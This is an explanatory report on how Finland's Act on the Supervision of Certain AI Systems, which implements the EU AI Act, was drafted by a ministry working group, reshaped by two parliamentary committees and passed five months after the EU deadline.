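# Who steered Finland's national law implementing the EU AI Act

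## What the AI Act required of Finland, and how a Finnish bill becomes law

Finland's Act on the Supervision of Certain AI Systems (the Supervision Act) names the authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act in Finland and empowers them to punish breaches. It began as government bill HE 46/2025, which the Government submitted to Parliament on 8 May 2025. EU law required such rules by 2 August 2025, but the Finnish law was set to take effect on 1 January 2026, five months late.

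A ministry and two parliamentary committees, rather than any single person, steered Finland's law implementing the EU AI Act. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment wrote the bill. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which judges whether bills are compatible with the constitution, forced a rewrite of the part on fines. The Commerce Committee then settled the final text and the starting date. Their roles depended on how much the EU had left open for Finland to decide and how the Finnish Parliament handles a bill.

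### What the AI Act regulates

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, and Finland could not rewrite its rules. It deals mostly with what people use AI systems for, and much less with how the systems work inside.

Article 5 bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation likely to cause significant harm. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must first manage the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment.

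An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's press release *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase* (2025) gives systems for recruiting workers and for distributing social security benefits as examples. A system in one of the Annex III areas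 is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that judgement, and the authorities may ask to see it.

Transparency duties apply more widely. Chatbot providers have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative systems have to mark the images, sound, video and text their systems produce.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build many different products. Finland has almost no say in this area, because the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the companies that provide these models.

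### What Finland had to do by 2 August 2025

Enforcement of everything else falls largely to the member states. Under the current wording, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* gives it, and under the Act's separate article on penalties, each state had to provide:

- at least one market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether AI systems meet the legal requirements and can order corrections;
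- at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale;
- a single point of contact, the one authority that links the country to the public, the EU and the other member states;
- rules on penalties, which the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

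Article 113 of the AI Act sets the deadline. The parts on notifying authorities, governance and penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. By that day, member states also had to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, and whether these were adequate.

Article 70 let Finland name one authority to do all the work or several to share it, according to its "organisational needs". Finland proposed ten market surveillance authorities. In the referral debate, recorded in the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 50/2025 rd* (2025), Minister of Economic Affairs Wille Rydman explained that Finland already divided product supervision among several agencies.

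The AI Act left Finland some choice over which authorities to name. It fixes the supervisor in some sectors, such as finance. For certain sensitive systems, including those in law enforcement, migration and justice, it limits the choice to data protection authorities or bodies that meet comparable conditions. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level*, a 2024 blog post, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended data protection authorities for those sensitive systems, asked states to consider them for most other Annex III uses, and argued that they should also be the single points of contact. These recommendations did not bind Finland, which gave its data protection ombudsman a share of the supervision but made Traficom, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency, the single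 point of contact. Because Article 70 reserves that role for a market surveillance authority, Traficom had to be a supervisor as well as a coordinator.

The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small firms. Member states could decide whether a court or another body imposes the fines, and to what extent public authorities have to pay them. Finland's Parliament would later disagree with the ministry about who should impose them.

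Some members wanted Finland to use this freedom sparingly. In the referral debate, Mikko Polvinen of the Finns Party, one of the governing parties, warned against building a heavier supervisory system than the EU requires.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

The timetable has changed since the ministry wrote the bill. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission put forward its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, followed on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply. As of December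 2026, the main dates are as follows.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| National authorities, penalties, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
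| New bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and for intimate images of real people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| A regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing AI systems) in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did nothing for Finland's own missed deadline. It left the date for naming authorities and laying down penalties where it was.

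The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation, attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and to the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule in setting up these authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. The recitals don't name any country, but Finland was among those whose lateness helped to justify the extension.

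The Finnish Government also supported the postponement. Its position appears in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2026 vp* (2026), the Constitutional Law Committee's (Perustuslakivaliokunta) opinion on the Omnibus proposal (separate from its opinion on the Finnish bill). The Government wanted more time for standards and for companies and public bodies to prepare. It asked for a clear final date and was ready to split the postponement from the rest of the package if that would get it adopted sooner.

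Rydman had told Parliament that supervision of high-risk systems would begin in stages in 2026 and 2027, which would give the Finnish authorities time to prepare. They now have until December 2027 for the first group of systems and August 2028 for the second. Until then, their work under the AI Act is mainly to enforce the bans and the transparency duties.

Finnish authorities will also supervise somewhat fewer systems. The European Union gave the AI Office exclusive power over most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore normally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The Finnish supervisor still oversees a Finnish firm's recruitment tool built on another company's model, as well as outside employers that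 use systems supervised by the AI Office. A Finnish authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, but it must send the request through Traficom, the single point of contact, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### From ministry to committee

A Finnish government bill starts in the ministry responsible for the subject. Officials draft the text, put it out for public consultation, and revise it. The Government as a whole then submits the bill to Parliament. Finland split its implementation of the AI Act into two bills. When the first reached Parliament in May 2025, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment was still collecting comments on its draft of the second, which was to deal with the sandbox.

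Parliament begins its handling of a bill with a referral debate. Members discuss the bill in general, without voting on its contents, and send it to a committee proposed by the Speaker's Council. The debate on HE 46/2025 was held on 14 May 2025, with at most half an hour set aside. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which had to write the report. The Constitutional Law Committee, the Transport and Communications Committee and the Education and Culture Committee were to give it their opinions. The EU deadline was then 80 days away. According to the Parliament of Finland's introduction, *Committees*, a committee usually needs one or two months for a matter and can need many more for a major reform.

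Most of the parliamentary work happens in the committee. An ordinary committee has 17 members, in proportion to the size of the party groups, and ministers do not sit on it. It meets in private, though its reports and minutes are public. It first hears experts, normally officials from the ministry that prepared the bill, then agencies, organisations and researchers. The members then hold a preparatory debate, and the committee's secretary drafts a report. The members discuss the draft in general, then go through any legislative text section by section. If they disagree, they vote, and they settle ties by drawing lots. A member who loses a vote can attach a reservation, a written dissent with its own proposals, to the report.

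The ministry stays involved while a committee considers the bill. The Parliament of Finland's committee manual, *Utskottshandboken 2023* (2023), tells a reporting committee to keep in touch with the ministry and normally to contact it before changing a government bill. The ministry should at least know about an important amendment beforehand. The committee may also ask the ministry to comment on what the experts have said. The officials who wrote the bill may therefore have done much to shape a committee's amendment, and the committee's report alone will not always show how much.

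### Opinions, and the one that counts most

The Commerce Committee could not finish its report until it had received the opinions requested from other committees, so one late opinion could delay the whole bill. It could proceed without an opinion only if the request was withdrawn or a time limit ran out.

Most of these opinions do not bind the committee that receives them, though according to the handbook it is good manners to address them in a suitable way. The Constitutional Law Committee's opinions are an exception. Finland has no constitutional court, and this committee of politicians, which hears constitutional scholars as experts, does much of what such a court does elsewhere. Under the constitution, it gives opinions on whether bills are constitutional and how they relate to human rights treaties.

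Two mechanisms give the Constitutional Law Committee's opinions force. The Speaker must check that the reporting committee has taken proper account of them, and may refuse to put a proposal to the vote if it conflicts with the constitution. Once a law is in force, a court must set aside any provision whose application would clearly conflict with the constitution, and the Constitutional Law Committee's opinion on the provision influences that judgement. The Parliament of Finland warns in the handbook that in extreme cases courts and authorities have been unable to apply provisions because a reporting committee ignored constitutional remarks, even remarks outside the opinion's formal conclusion. The opinions carry special weight only on constitutional points, so the Constitutional Law Committee's comments on drafting technique count for no more than any other committee's.

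Once the committee's report is ready, the bill returns to the full Parliament for two readings. In the first, members debate the report and decide the content of the law. They can amend the bill at this point, but a government with a majority can normally get the committee's text passed, which is why the committee stage matters so much. In the second reading, held no earlier than the third day after the first ends, members can only accept or reject the bill. The President then confirms the act.

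### Is there a Finnish rapporteur?

According to the Parliament of Finland's account of its committees, a committee's secretary, who is a parliamentary official, drafts its report. Finland has no equivalent of the European Parliament's rapporteur, a committee member appointed for each legislative proposal who drafts the report, looks for compromises and usually becomes the proposal's public face.

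Finnish politicians do fill parts of the role. A committee can decide which member will present its report to the full Parliament, and it can set up a subcommittee to prepare a draft. According to the handbook, party groups with more than one member on a committee usually choose one of them to lead the others and keep the group informed. But this is a party post with no formal responsibility for the text of the bill.

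The committee secretary drafts the report, but the members decide what it says. The draft has to follow from their debate, and they can change any line or demand a new draft. A Finnish committee report lists every member who took part in the decisive reading, along with any reservations. Those names, and the differences between the bill, the opinions and the final report, are the best evidence of who changed what.

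## The ministry, ministers and officials who prepared the bill

Officials from eight ministries settled most of HE 46/2025 before it reached Parliament. They worked in a group that the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment set up on 25 April 2024, a few months before the AI Act entered into force. Its task was to prepare Finland's implementation of the regulation, and its term ran until 30 June 2026, which left time for both bills.

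### The working group

The bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi* (Suomen hallitus [Finnish Government], 2025), lists the other seven ministries: the Interior, Justice, Finance, Social Affairs and Health, Education and Culture, Transport and Communications, and Foreign Affairs. The group met 16 times over this bill. It wrote its proposal in the form of a government bill, so its members discussed the wording of the law itself.

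Sami Kivivasara of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment chaired the group. Three colleagues from the same ministry, Nathalie Dahl, Maria Hauptmann and Lasse Laitinen, formed its secretariat. At later meetings Dahl and Hauptmann presented the proposed changes and officials from the other ministries responded, so the two probably contributed heavily to the text, though the minutes don't record who drafted which section. The regular members included Miikka Hiltunen from the Ministry of Justice, Antti Helin from Finance, Victor Nyberg from Education and Culture, and Aino Salmi from the Interior.

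The group gave its final approval to the first bill on 21 March 2025. According to the minutes of that meeting, *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 21. kokous* (2025), from the ministry (TEM in Finnish), the officials approved the last changes to the text but could not settle funding for the new supervisors. Eight days earlier, the Ministry of Finance had proposed a spending plan with no extra money for them, and the individual ministries could only reply in writing.

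### One supervisor or many

The biggest organisational choice was whether a single authority should supervise AI. The group considered the Finnish Safety and Chemicals Agency (Tukes), Traficom and the data protection ombudsman for the role. Tukes and Traficom already did market surveillance, with Traficom covering pleasure craft and radio equipment. The ombudsman did none, but had told the ministry that the office could supervise systems that depend mainly on personal data, which many AI systems do not use.

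A single supervisor could have gathered Finland's AI specialists in one place and would probably have interpreted the AI Act more consistently than ten authorities. The existing product supervisors had told the ministry that the work would require expertise they did not have.

The Finnish government argued against a central AI authority using the example of a lift with an AI system as a safety component. Tukes already supervises lifts, so Tukes and the AI authority would have to agree, possibly case by case, on who was responsible for what, and the manufacturer would have to deal with both. The central authority would also need experts on every kind of product and would have to take them from the agencies that employ them now.

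The group also objected to the cost. It thought the whole job was too big to add to any existing agency, so Finland would have needed a new one. If AI then spread into every sector and the new agency proved too rigid, the state would have to pay again to close it and distribute its work. The other authorities would have to learn about AI in any case. EU law also favoured existing supervisors. Article 74 of the AI Act makes the existing product supervisor the default for AI in regulated products, although a state may choose another.

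The lift example is convincing for products but less so for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, because nobody in Finland had done market surveillance of those systems before. The group gave most of these areas to the data protection ombudsman, who knew the subject matter but had no experience of this type of supervision. The AI Act left the group little choice in some of these areas.

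The ministry accepted that ten supervisors might interpret the same rules differently or disagree over jurisdiction, and it relied on the single point of contact to prevent this. Tukes ruled itself out. It hosts a contact point for product supervision, but that body must stay independent of the supervisors, and the new role was reserved for one of them. The group preferred Traficom to the ombudsman, despite the European Data Protection Board's recommendation, because Traficom already coordinated Finland's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms, and was about to receive a similar job under the EU's Data Act.

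The National Emergency Supply Agency did not become a supervisor of critical infrastructure, because its work depends on cooperation with the companies it would have had to supervise. The ministry gave itself the task of approving the outside bodies that assess biometric systems, after considering the Ministry of Justice, which had no experience of such bodies, and Traficom, whose field seemed too remote.

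Finland had few foreign examples to copy, since most member states were still planning. Spain had created a single AI agency. The Netherlands intended to give its data protection authority responsibility for most of the Annex III uses. Sweden had asked an investigator for proposals by 30 September 2025, which was after the EU deadline.

### What the consultation changed

The ministry published its draft on 24 October 2024 and accepted comments from anyone until 4 December. 116 organisations and individuals responded. The Swedish-language version of the draft law, the Finnish government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning som kompletterar EU:s förordning*, differs from the bill of May 2025 in several places.

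| Subject | Draft, October 2024 | Bill, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines that the sanctions board decides | €300,000 or more | Over €100,000 |
| Minimum fine | €1,000 for a person, €10,000 for others | None |
| Supervisor of AI at Kela, the social insurance institution | Kela's trustees, who are members of Parliament | Valvira, the welfare and health supervisor |
| Supervisor of AI in water services | A regional government centre in South Savo | Tukes |
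| Traficom as single point of contact | Liaison with the EU and expert support | Also coordination of the supervisors |
| Bodies outside the law's scope | No general provision | Parliament's own proceedings and the highest overseers of legality, among others |

Several of these changes came from other parts of the state. Oikeusministeriö (2024), the Ministry of Justice, had a member in the working group but still sent 14 pages of criticism. Its sharpest objection concerned Kela's trustees, whom Parliament elects from among its own members to oversee the institution. Under the draft, these politicians would have had to conduct inspections, prohibit AI systems and impose fines. The ministry thought nobody had considered this properly and called a change essential.

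The Ministry of Justice was also uneasy about the fines. The draft listed more than 60 punishable acts and often left unclear which article of the AI Act contained the duty a company had broken. In 2021, when considering the Commission's original proposal for the Act, the Constitutional Law Committee had warned that penalties for almost any partial failure would be too vague. But the ministry supported the draft's limiting of fines to breaches that an authority can judge without open-ended criteria.

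The division of fining powers was hard to follow even for lawyers. A Traficom official would have imposed fines up to €100,000, the agency's own sanctions panel those between €100,000 and €300,000, and the new sanctions board anything higher. The ministry lowered the board's threshold to €100,000, which removed the middle level. It explained that other Finnish laws implementing EU rules used the same figure and that a board with more cases could do more to keep fines consistent. The AI Act doesn't set a minimum fine, and the ministry struggled to justify any particular amount, so it dropped the minimum.

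The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the Government's actions, was less critical. In Oikeuskanslerinvirasto's *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi tekoälyasetuksen toimeenpanoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2024), the Chancellor's office found the draft mostly well prepared and said supervision could legally be divided among authorities as long as each one's powers were clear. It declined to judge whether the model was wise. It insisted that the new supervisors could not oversee the Chancellor or the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who stand above them in the constitutional order, and asked for a provision on the law's scope. The bill included both points.

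The redraft did not resolve another of the Chancellor's concerns, that companies might be treated unequally if many authorities could impose fines, especially if the fines were very large. The data protection ombudsman might also be investigating the same conduct under data protection law. A company can't lawfully be fined twice for one act, so the office asked whether the case would simply go to the authority that finished first. The bill still let individual supervisors impose fines of up to €100,000.

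The Chancellor examined the revised text again in March 2025 and saw no obstacle to submitting it. The ministry made a few last corrections, including one to its request for the Constitutional Law Committee's view. It now asked the committee about Parliament's position under the law and dropped the question about the highest overseers of legality, because it considered the constitutional position clear there.

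Companies' interests had less effect on the sections of the law. In its summary of the replies, the Finnish government reported calls for little bureaucracy, fast decisions, good guidance and attention to small firms, but did not name who had made them. Some respondents worried about the cost and time of compliance, especially for medical devices, which already take a long time to approve. The ministry expanded its assessment of the effects on business. It refused to turn Traficom's expert support into a general advice service because it wanted companies to get advice from the authority that knows their sector. Traficom could still publish general guidance, and the ministry left a national service point for companies for later study.

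Respondents also disagreed about how many supervisors there should be. Several supported the ministry's model, while others wanted one authority or a few. The ministry reconsidered the alternatives and kept its plan, but gave Traficom the explicit duty to coordinate listed in the table.

### Two ministers of economic affairs

Wille Rydman of the Finns Party was Minister of Economic Affairs while officials wrote the bill, and he presented it to Parliament on 14 May 2025. According to the parliamentary record, Rydman conceded that the law might make it harder for companies to bring AI systems to market, but said clear and predictable rules could help Finnish AI companies compete. He said authorities would focus on guidance before supervision began, and would at first pay for the work out of their existing budgets.

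This fits the programme of Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government, which the ministry quoted at the start of the bill. The programme promises to steer EU rules on AI and data in an "enabling, balanced" direction and to add as few national rules as possible. The ministry could not change the AI Act's duties for companies, so the aim is easier to see in what it left out. It proposed no new agency or criminal penalties, and it decided against a separate system of formal warnings because the existing market surveillance law already let authorities order a company to fix a problem.

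Rydman's party colleague Merja Rasinkangas supported the bill but warned that overregulation must not drive technology companies out of Europe. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Social Democrat who had worked on the AI Act as a member of the European Parliament, was tired of arguing about whether to regulate at all. She thought a shortage of people to advise companies, rather than regulation itself, would hold back growth. She also mentioned newspaper reports that the minister had few days left in the post.

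Rydman was Minister of Economic Affairs until June 2025, according to MTV Uutiset, the news service of a Finnish broadcaster, and returned to the Government in 2026 as Minister of Social Affairs and Health. Sakari Puisto, also of the Finns Party, succeeded him as Minister of Economic Affairs. Puisto still held the post on 20 July 2026, when he represented Finland at a meeting of EU ministers in Dublin, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Elinkeinoministeri Puisto Dublinissa EU:n kilpailukykyministerien kokouksessa* (2026).

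Sakari Puisto chaired the Economic Affairs Committee before he became minister, according to *Briefly in English*, the biography on his website. This is the Commerce Committee, so he moved from the committee that was handling the bill to the ministry that had written it.

Puisto's own influence on the legislation is harder to trace. The working group's minutes from the summer of 2025 and from May 2026 show officials deciding on the wording and mention no instruction from the minister. Ministers do not attend such meetings, however, and Puisto could still have given instructions elsewhere.

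### The second-phase bill

While Parliament considered the first bill, the same officials worked on the second. Under their draft, Traficom would set up and run the regulatory sandbox and decide which companies to admit. Other supervisors would help in their own fields. The bill would also regulate tests of some high-risk systems in real conditions outside the sandbox, and create a register of AI safety components in critical infrastructure. Another part covered permits for law enforcement authorities that use biometric systems to identify people after the event, for example from recordings.

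The consultation ended on 2 June 2025. The Ministry of Finance (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2025) agreed that Traficom was the right host, but opposed the technical testing environment mentioned in the draft. The AI Act does not require one, and the ministry thought the money would be better spent on advice about the rules, which only authorities can give. It also wanted the permit procedure to cover real-time identification. Customs, which the ministry is responsible for, had held that power under Finnish law before the AI Act, and the ministry did not want to lose it.

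The working group went through the replies on 12 June. According to the minutes, TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 25. kokous* (2025), respondents generally supported a single sandbox but saw a conflict in Traficom's position, because the agency would advise a company during testing and might later have to investigate it as a supervisor. Traficom could separate the two jobs internally, but this would take more staff. The group still expected to send the bill to Parliament in January 2026, with the law taking effect on 1 April.

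Antti Helin of the Ministry of Finance chaired the meeting on 23 June where a dispute came up about Traficom's authority over the other supervisors. Critics had objected that Traficom could not make decisions that bind another authority. The members discussed whether Traficom should instead have to follow the relevant supervisor's opinion when it admits a company to the sandbox. They also had to work out whose advice would protect a company from a later fine. TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 26. kokous* (2025) records no decision on either point, only that the European Commission's detailed sandbox rules, which had not yet appeared, would affect the outcome. The revised text left Customs out of the sandbox.

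Other questions were easier. On 14 August the group concluded that Traficom did not need a separate task of helping other supervisors with tests in real-world conditions, because its general duty to provide expert support already covered this. According to TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 27. kokous* (2025), the bill would not regulate real-time biometric identification, contrary to the Ministry of Finance's position. The Ministry of the Interior was rewriting the part on biometric identification after the event.

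The plan for April 2026 failed, and in late May the group was still going through the bill section by section, as TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 32. kokous* (2026) shows. In March and April the supervisors had commented on a new division of their responsibilities, and the group now approved most of it. It could not finish the parts that depended on the Commission's rules or on the Digital Omnibus, and it postponed the rules on the infrastructure register until its next meeting. The members set their last meeting for 25 June, five days before their term ended. The second bill was then still a draft, but the Omnibus has since given Finland another year to open its sandbox.

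## What Parliament changed, and why the law came five months late

Parliament kept most of the ministry's plan for who should supervise AI but rewrote the plan for who should impose fines. The Constitutional Law Committee forced the rewrite by refusing to let the main law pass as an ordinary law with the fines as drafted. The Commerce Committee then changed the text, and on one point went further than the Constitutional Law Committee had asked.

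### Who handled the bill

The Commerce Committee made its decision on 21 November 2025, with Timo Mehtälä of the opposition Centre Party as temporary chair. Its former chair, Sakari Puisto, was by then the minister responsible for the bill. The committee's report, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp* (2025), lists 15 members who took part, none of them a regular chair or a deputy chair, and names no rapporteur. Maiju Tuominen, the committee's counsel, served as secretary and so probably drafted the report.

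Mehtälä's position is weak evidence of influence, because a temporary chair runs the meeting and others had been working on the text for months by November.

The committee's hearing plan dates from 13 May, the day before the referral debate. The committee heard officials, four of the future supervisors, business associations, a cognitive scientist and Teosto, which collects royalties for composers. The Finnish Consumers' Union replied that it had nothing to say, and no other consumer or civil rights organisation appears among those who gave evidence. AMD Silo AI, an AI developer, was on the plan but was not heard.

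Nathalie Dahl and Maria Hauptmann, who had presented the changes to the bill in the ministry's working group, explained the bill to the Commerce Committee, as did Antti Helin of the Ministry of Finance. All three also appeared before the Constitutional Law Committee. The officials who prepared the bill were therefore available at both stages where Parliament reworked it, and they probably helped to find the replacement provisions.

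### What the Constitutional Law Committee objected to

The Government believed its bill was constitutional but still asked for an opinion. The Constitutional Law Committee gave it on 2 October 2025, in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 33/2025 vp* (2025), after hearing four law professors and receiving written statements from two more. Heikki Vestman of the National Coalition Party, the prime minister's party, chaired the committee. Wille Rydman, who had introduced the bill as minister in May, took part as deputy chair. Vestman also sat on the Commerce Committee and took part in its decision in November.

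The bill contained five laws: the Supervision Act and amendments to four existing acts. The committee found that Parliament could pass the amendments as ordinary laws, by a simple majority, but could pass the Supervision Act that way only if the Commerce Committee took proper account of the remarks on fines. Otherwise the act would have needed the procedure for constitutional amendments, which requires a two-thirds majority and normally a wait until after the next election.

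The main problem was that a company could not easily work out what it might be fined for. Ten sections of the bill dealt with fines, mostly by referring to articles of the AI Act. Finnish constitutional practice allows a law to punish breaches of rules written elsewhere, but the chain of references must be precise and the penalty provision must itself give some description of the forbidden act. The committee accepted that most of the references were correct but found the whole set so large and hard to follow that it did not fully meet this standard.

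The bill's rules on maximum fines had a similar defect. They referred to four paragraphs of Article 99, the AI Act's article on penalties, without specifying which applied to which breach. Readers therefore had to work out which of the Act's three maximums (the highest is €35 million) applied to a given offence.

These sums also concerned the committee because the AI Act applies them to private individuals as well as companies. It wrote that maximum fines of this size for individuals would be constitutionally problematic in a purely Finnish law. Finland had failed to win any national discretion over them in the EU negotiations, so the committee could not lower them. It asked instead for an explicit duty to weigh each fine against the seriousness of the breach, and made this a condition if the AI Act left room for it. The committee had received advice that the Act did, because Article 99 requires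 appropriate procedural safeguards.

The committee also disliked the €100,000 threshold separating the supervisors' fines from those of the sanctions board. It thought several authorities might treat similar cases differently, and that the bill did not make clear which of them could impose a fine in a given case. In some agencies, a single official might decide the fine. When Finland adapted its law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in 2018, the committee had insisted that a body with several members decide the fines, to protect independence and impartiality. It now told the Commerce Committee to lower the threshold for constitutional reasons, but gave no figure.

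The committee wrote that the Commerce Committee should make two other changes, but did not make them a condition. It found that the chapter naming the supervisors was not precise enough throughout, and it wanted Parliament's own agencies to fall outside the law. The bill had exempted agencies other than the Parliamentary Office only where their AI systems were closely connected with parliamentary proceedings. The committee worried that an inspector could not always separate an agency's administration from the work of Parliament, which no outside body may supervise.

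### How the Commerce Committee answered

The Commerce Committee acted on every objection, including those it could lawfully have ignored.

| Objection | Condition for an ordinary law? | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Offences hard to identify | Yes, where EU law left room for greater precision | Prohibited practices written out in section 21; some other offences deleted |
| Maximum fines unclear | Yes, on the same terms | New section 23 links each maximum to particular sections |
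| No explicit proportionality test | Yes, if EU law allowed one | Section 23 requires the test in every case |
| Supervisors, sometimes single officials, fining up to €100,000 | Yes: lower the threshold | Threshold abolished; the sanctions board decides every fine |
| Vague division of powers | No | Section 3 made more precise |
| Parliament's agencies partly covered | No | All of them excluded |

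Removing the threshold went beyond the constitutional demand. Under the bill, an existing panel with several members would have decided the data protection ombudsman's smaller fines, and the Financial Supervisory Authority's board would have decided that authority's smaller fines. Neither arrangement left the decision to one official, but the Commerce Committee dropped both. A supervisor now proposes a fine, and the sanctions board can accept the amount, raise it, lower it or impose nothing.

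The committee argued that having one decision-maker would make it clear who has the power to fine, and would make early decisions more consistent and predictable. The change also dealt with much of the Chancellor of Justice's concern about unequal treatment. But even small, simple cases now have to go before a board. The committee noted that Parliament could reconsider the system once there was some experience of it.

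The bill referred to Article 5 of the AI Act for the prohibited practices, but the committee copied the bans into Finnish law. Section 21 contains seven of the eight bans, omitting the one on certain real-time biometric identification by law enforcement. The committee left out bans that only a public authority could break in Finland, because the law does not allow fines against public authorities.

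Copying made the law easier to read but harder to keep up to date. Section 21 as enacted in 2025 lacks the EU's two new bans, on sexual abuse material and intimate images. *EU tekoalyasetus* (2026), a presentation by the industry association Teknologiateollisuus, lists December 2026 as the date they start to apply. Parliament must add them to the list before the sanctions board can fine a company under that section for breaking them. A plain reference to Article 5 would probably have covered them automatically.

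The Commerce Committee also deleted offences that overlapped with other laws. Providers of high-risk systems no longer risk a fine under the AI law for failing accessibility requirements, which authorities already enforce under separate legislation. The committee also removed the fine these providers would have faced for omitting the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, because misuse of the mark is already a crime.

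The committee also deleted a provision that matters more to ordinary people. It would have allowed a fine against an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about someone without telling them. The committee removed it because it was unclear whether the AI Act's article on penalties covered the duty to inform people, and because data protection law probably covers part of the same duty. The duty still exists under EU law, but the Supervision Act sets no fine for breaching it.

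Even after these cuts, the law lists about 60 punishable acts, roughly as many as the ministry's first draft. Most of the sections still refer the reader to the AI Act for the details. The amendments clearly fixed the maximum fines and the proportionality test but did less to address the complaint about complexity. The Commerce Committee's report lists no second opinion from the Constitutional Law Committee on the rewritten text.

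The changes to the supervisors clarified their roles and updated the list. The bill had named Tukes and Customs together as supervisors of toys containing AI. The final text gives Customs its own share, which follows existing product law, and Tukes the rest. The committee also had to account for a reform of regional administration. On 1 January 2026, a new Finnish Supervisory Agency (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto) took over the work of Valvira and most of the supervisory work of the regional state agencies, so three of the ten supervisors in the bill became one.

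### The readings in December

The full Parliament changed nothing in the Commerce Committee's text. The record of the first reading, on 2 December, four months after the EU deadline, contains two speeches, both from governing parties. Juha Hänninen of the National Coalition Party repeated almost word for word what he had said in the referral debate in May. He described the police and the Border Guard as authorities that supervise AI in their own fields, although the bill gave neither that role. Jaana Strandman of the Finns Party said that Parliament must make sure the legislation was ready in time. Members then approved the contents of all five laws as the committee had proposed.

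The second reading began just after eleven at night on 10 December, and Hänninen gave his speech for the third time. The debate record shows that Hanna Holopainen of the Greens proposed changing the reasoning in the committee's report, but not the laws, because of the lack of money for the supervisors. Parliament passed all five laws on 12 December. The record of the final decision shows a vote on Holopainen's proposal but none on the laws.

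President Alexander Stubb approved the Supervision Act on 22 December, and Puisto countersigned it as minister. Finlex (2025), the state's legal database, lists it as Act 1377/2025, in force from 1 January 2026. MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU's AI Act takes effect* (2026) reported that the data protection ombudsman confirmed a few days later that the act had taken effect.

### Where the time went

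| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | Government submits the bill | – |
| 14 May | Referral debate | 6 |
| 2 August | EU deadline passes | 80 |
| 2 October | Constitutional Law Committee's opinion | 61 |
| 21 November | Commerce Committee's report | 50 |
| 2 December | First reading | 11 |
| 12 December | Parliament passes the laws | 10 |
| 22 December | President approves the Supervision Act | 10 |
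| 1 January 2026 | Supervision Act enters into force | 10 |

The Commerce Committee attributed the delay to the Government. It wrote in its report that the bill had arrived only on 8 May, too late for Parliament to start on it within the spring timetable for urgent government bills. Its hearing plan fits this account, since the committee marked the bill "unscheduled" on 13 May.

The explanation convincingly accounts for the missed August deadline. The Government left Parliament less than three months, including the summer break, for a bill that three other committees had to examine. The bill reached Parliament seven weeks after the ministry's working group approved its text on 21 March.

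The late start doesn't explain the whole delay. The Commerce Committee could not finish without the Constitutional Law Committee's opinion, which came 141 days after the referral debate and two months after the deadline. The dates don't show how much of that time the Constitutional Law Committee spent on the bill and how much the bill spent waiting over the summer, so they are poor evidence that the committee worked slowly.

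Fixing the rules on fines then took up at least part of the next 50 days. The ministry was partly responsible for this, because the Ministry of Justice had warned it during the 2024 consultation that the offences were unclear. A clearer bill would probably have needed less rewriting in the autumn.

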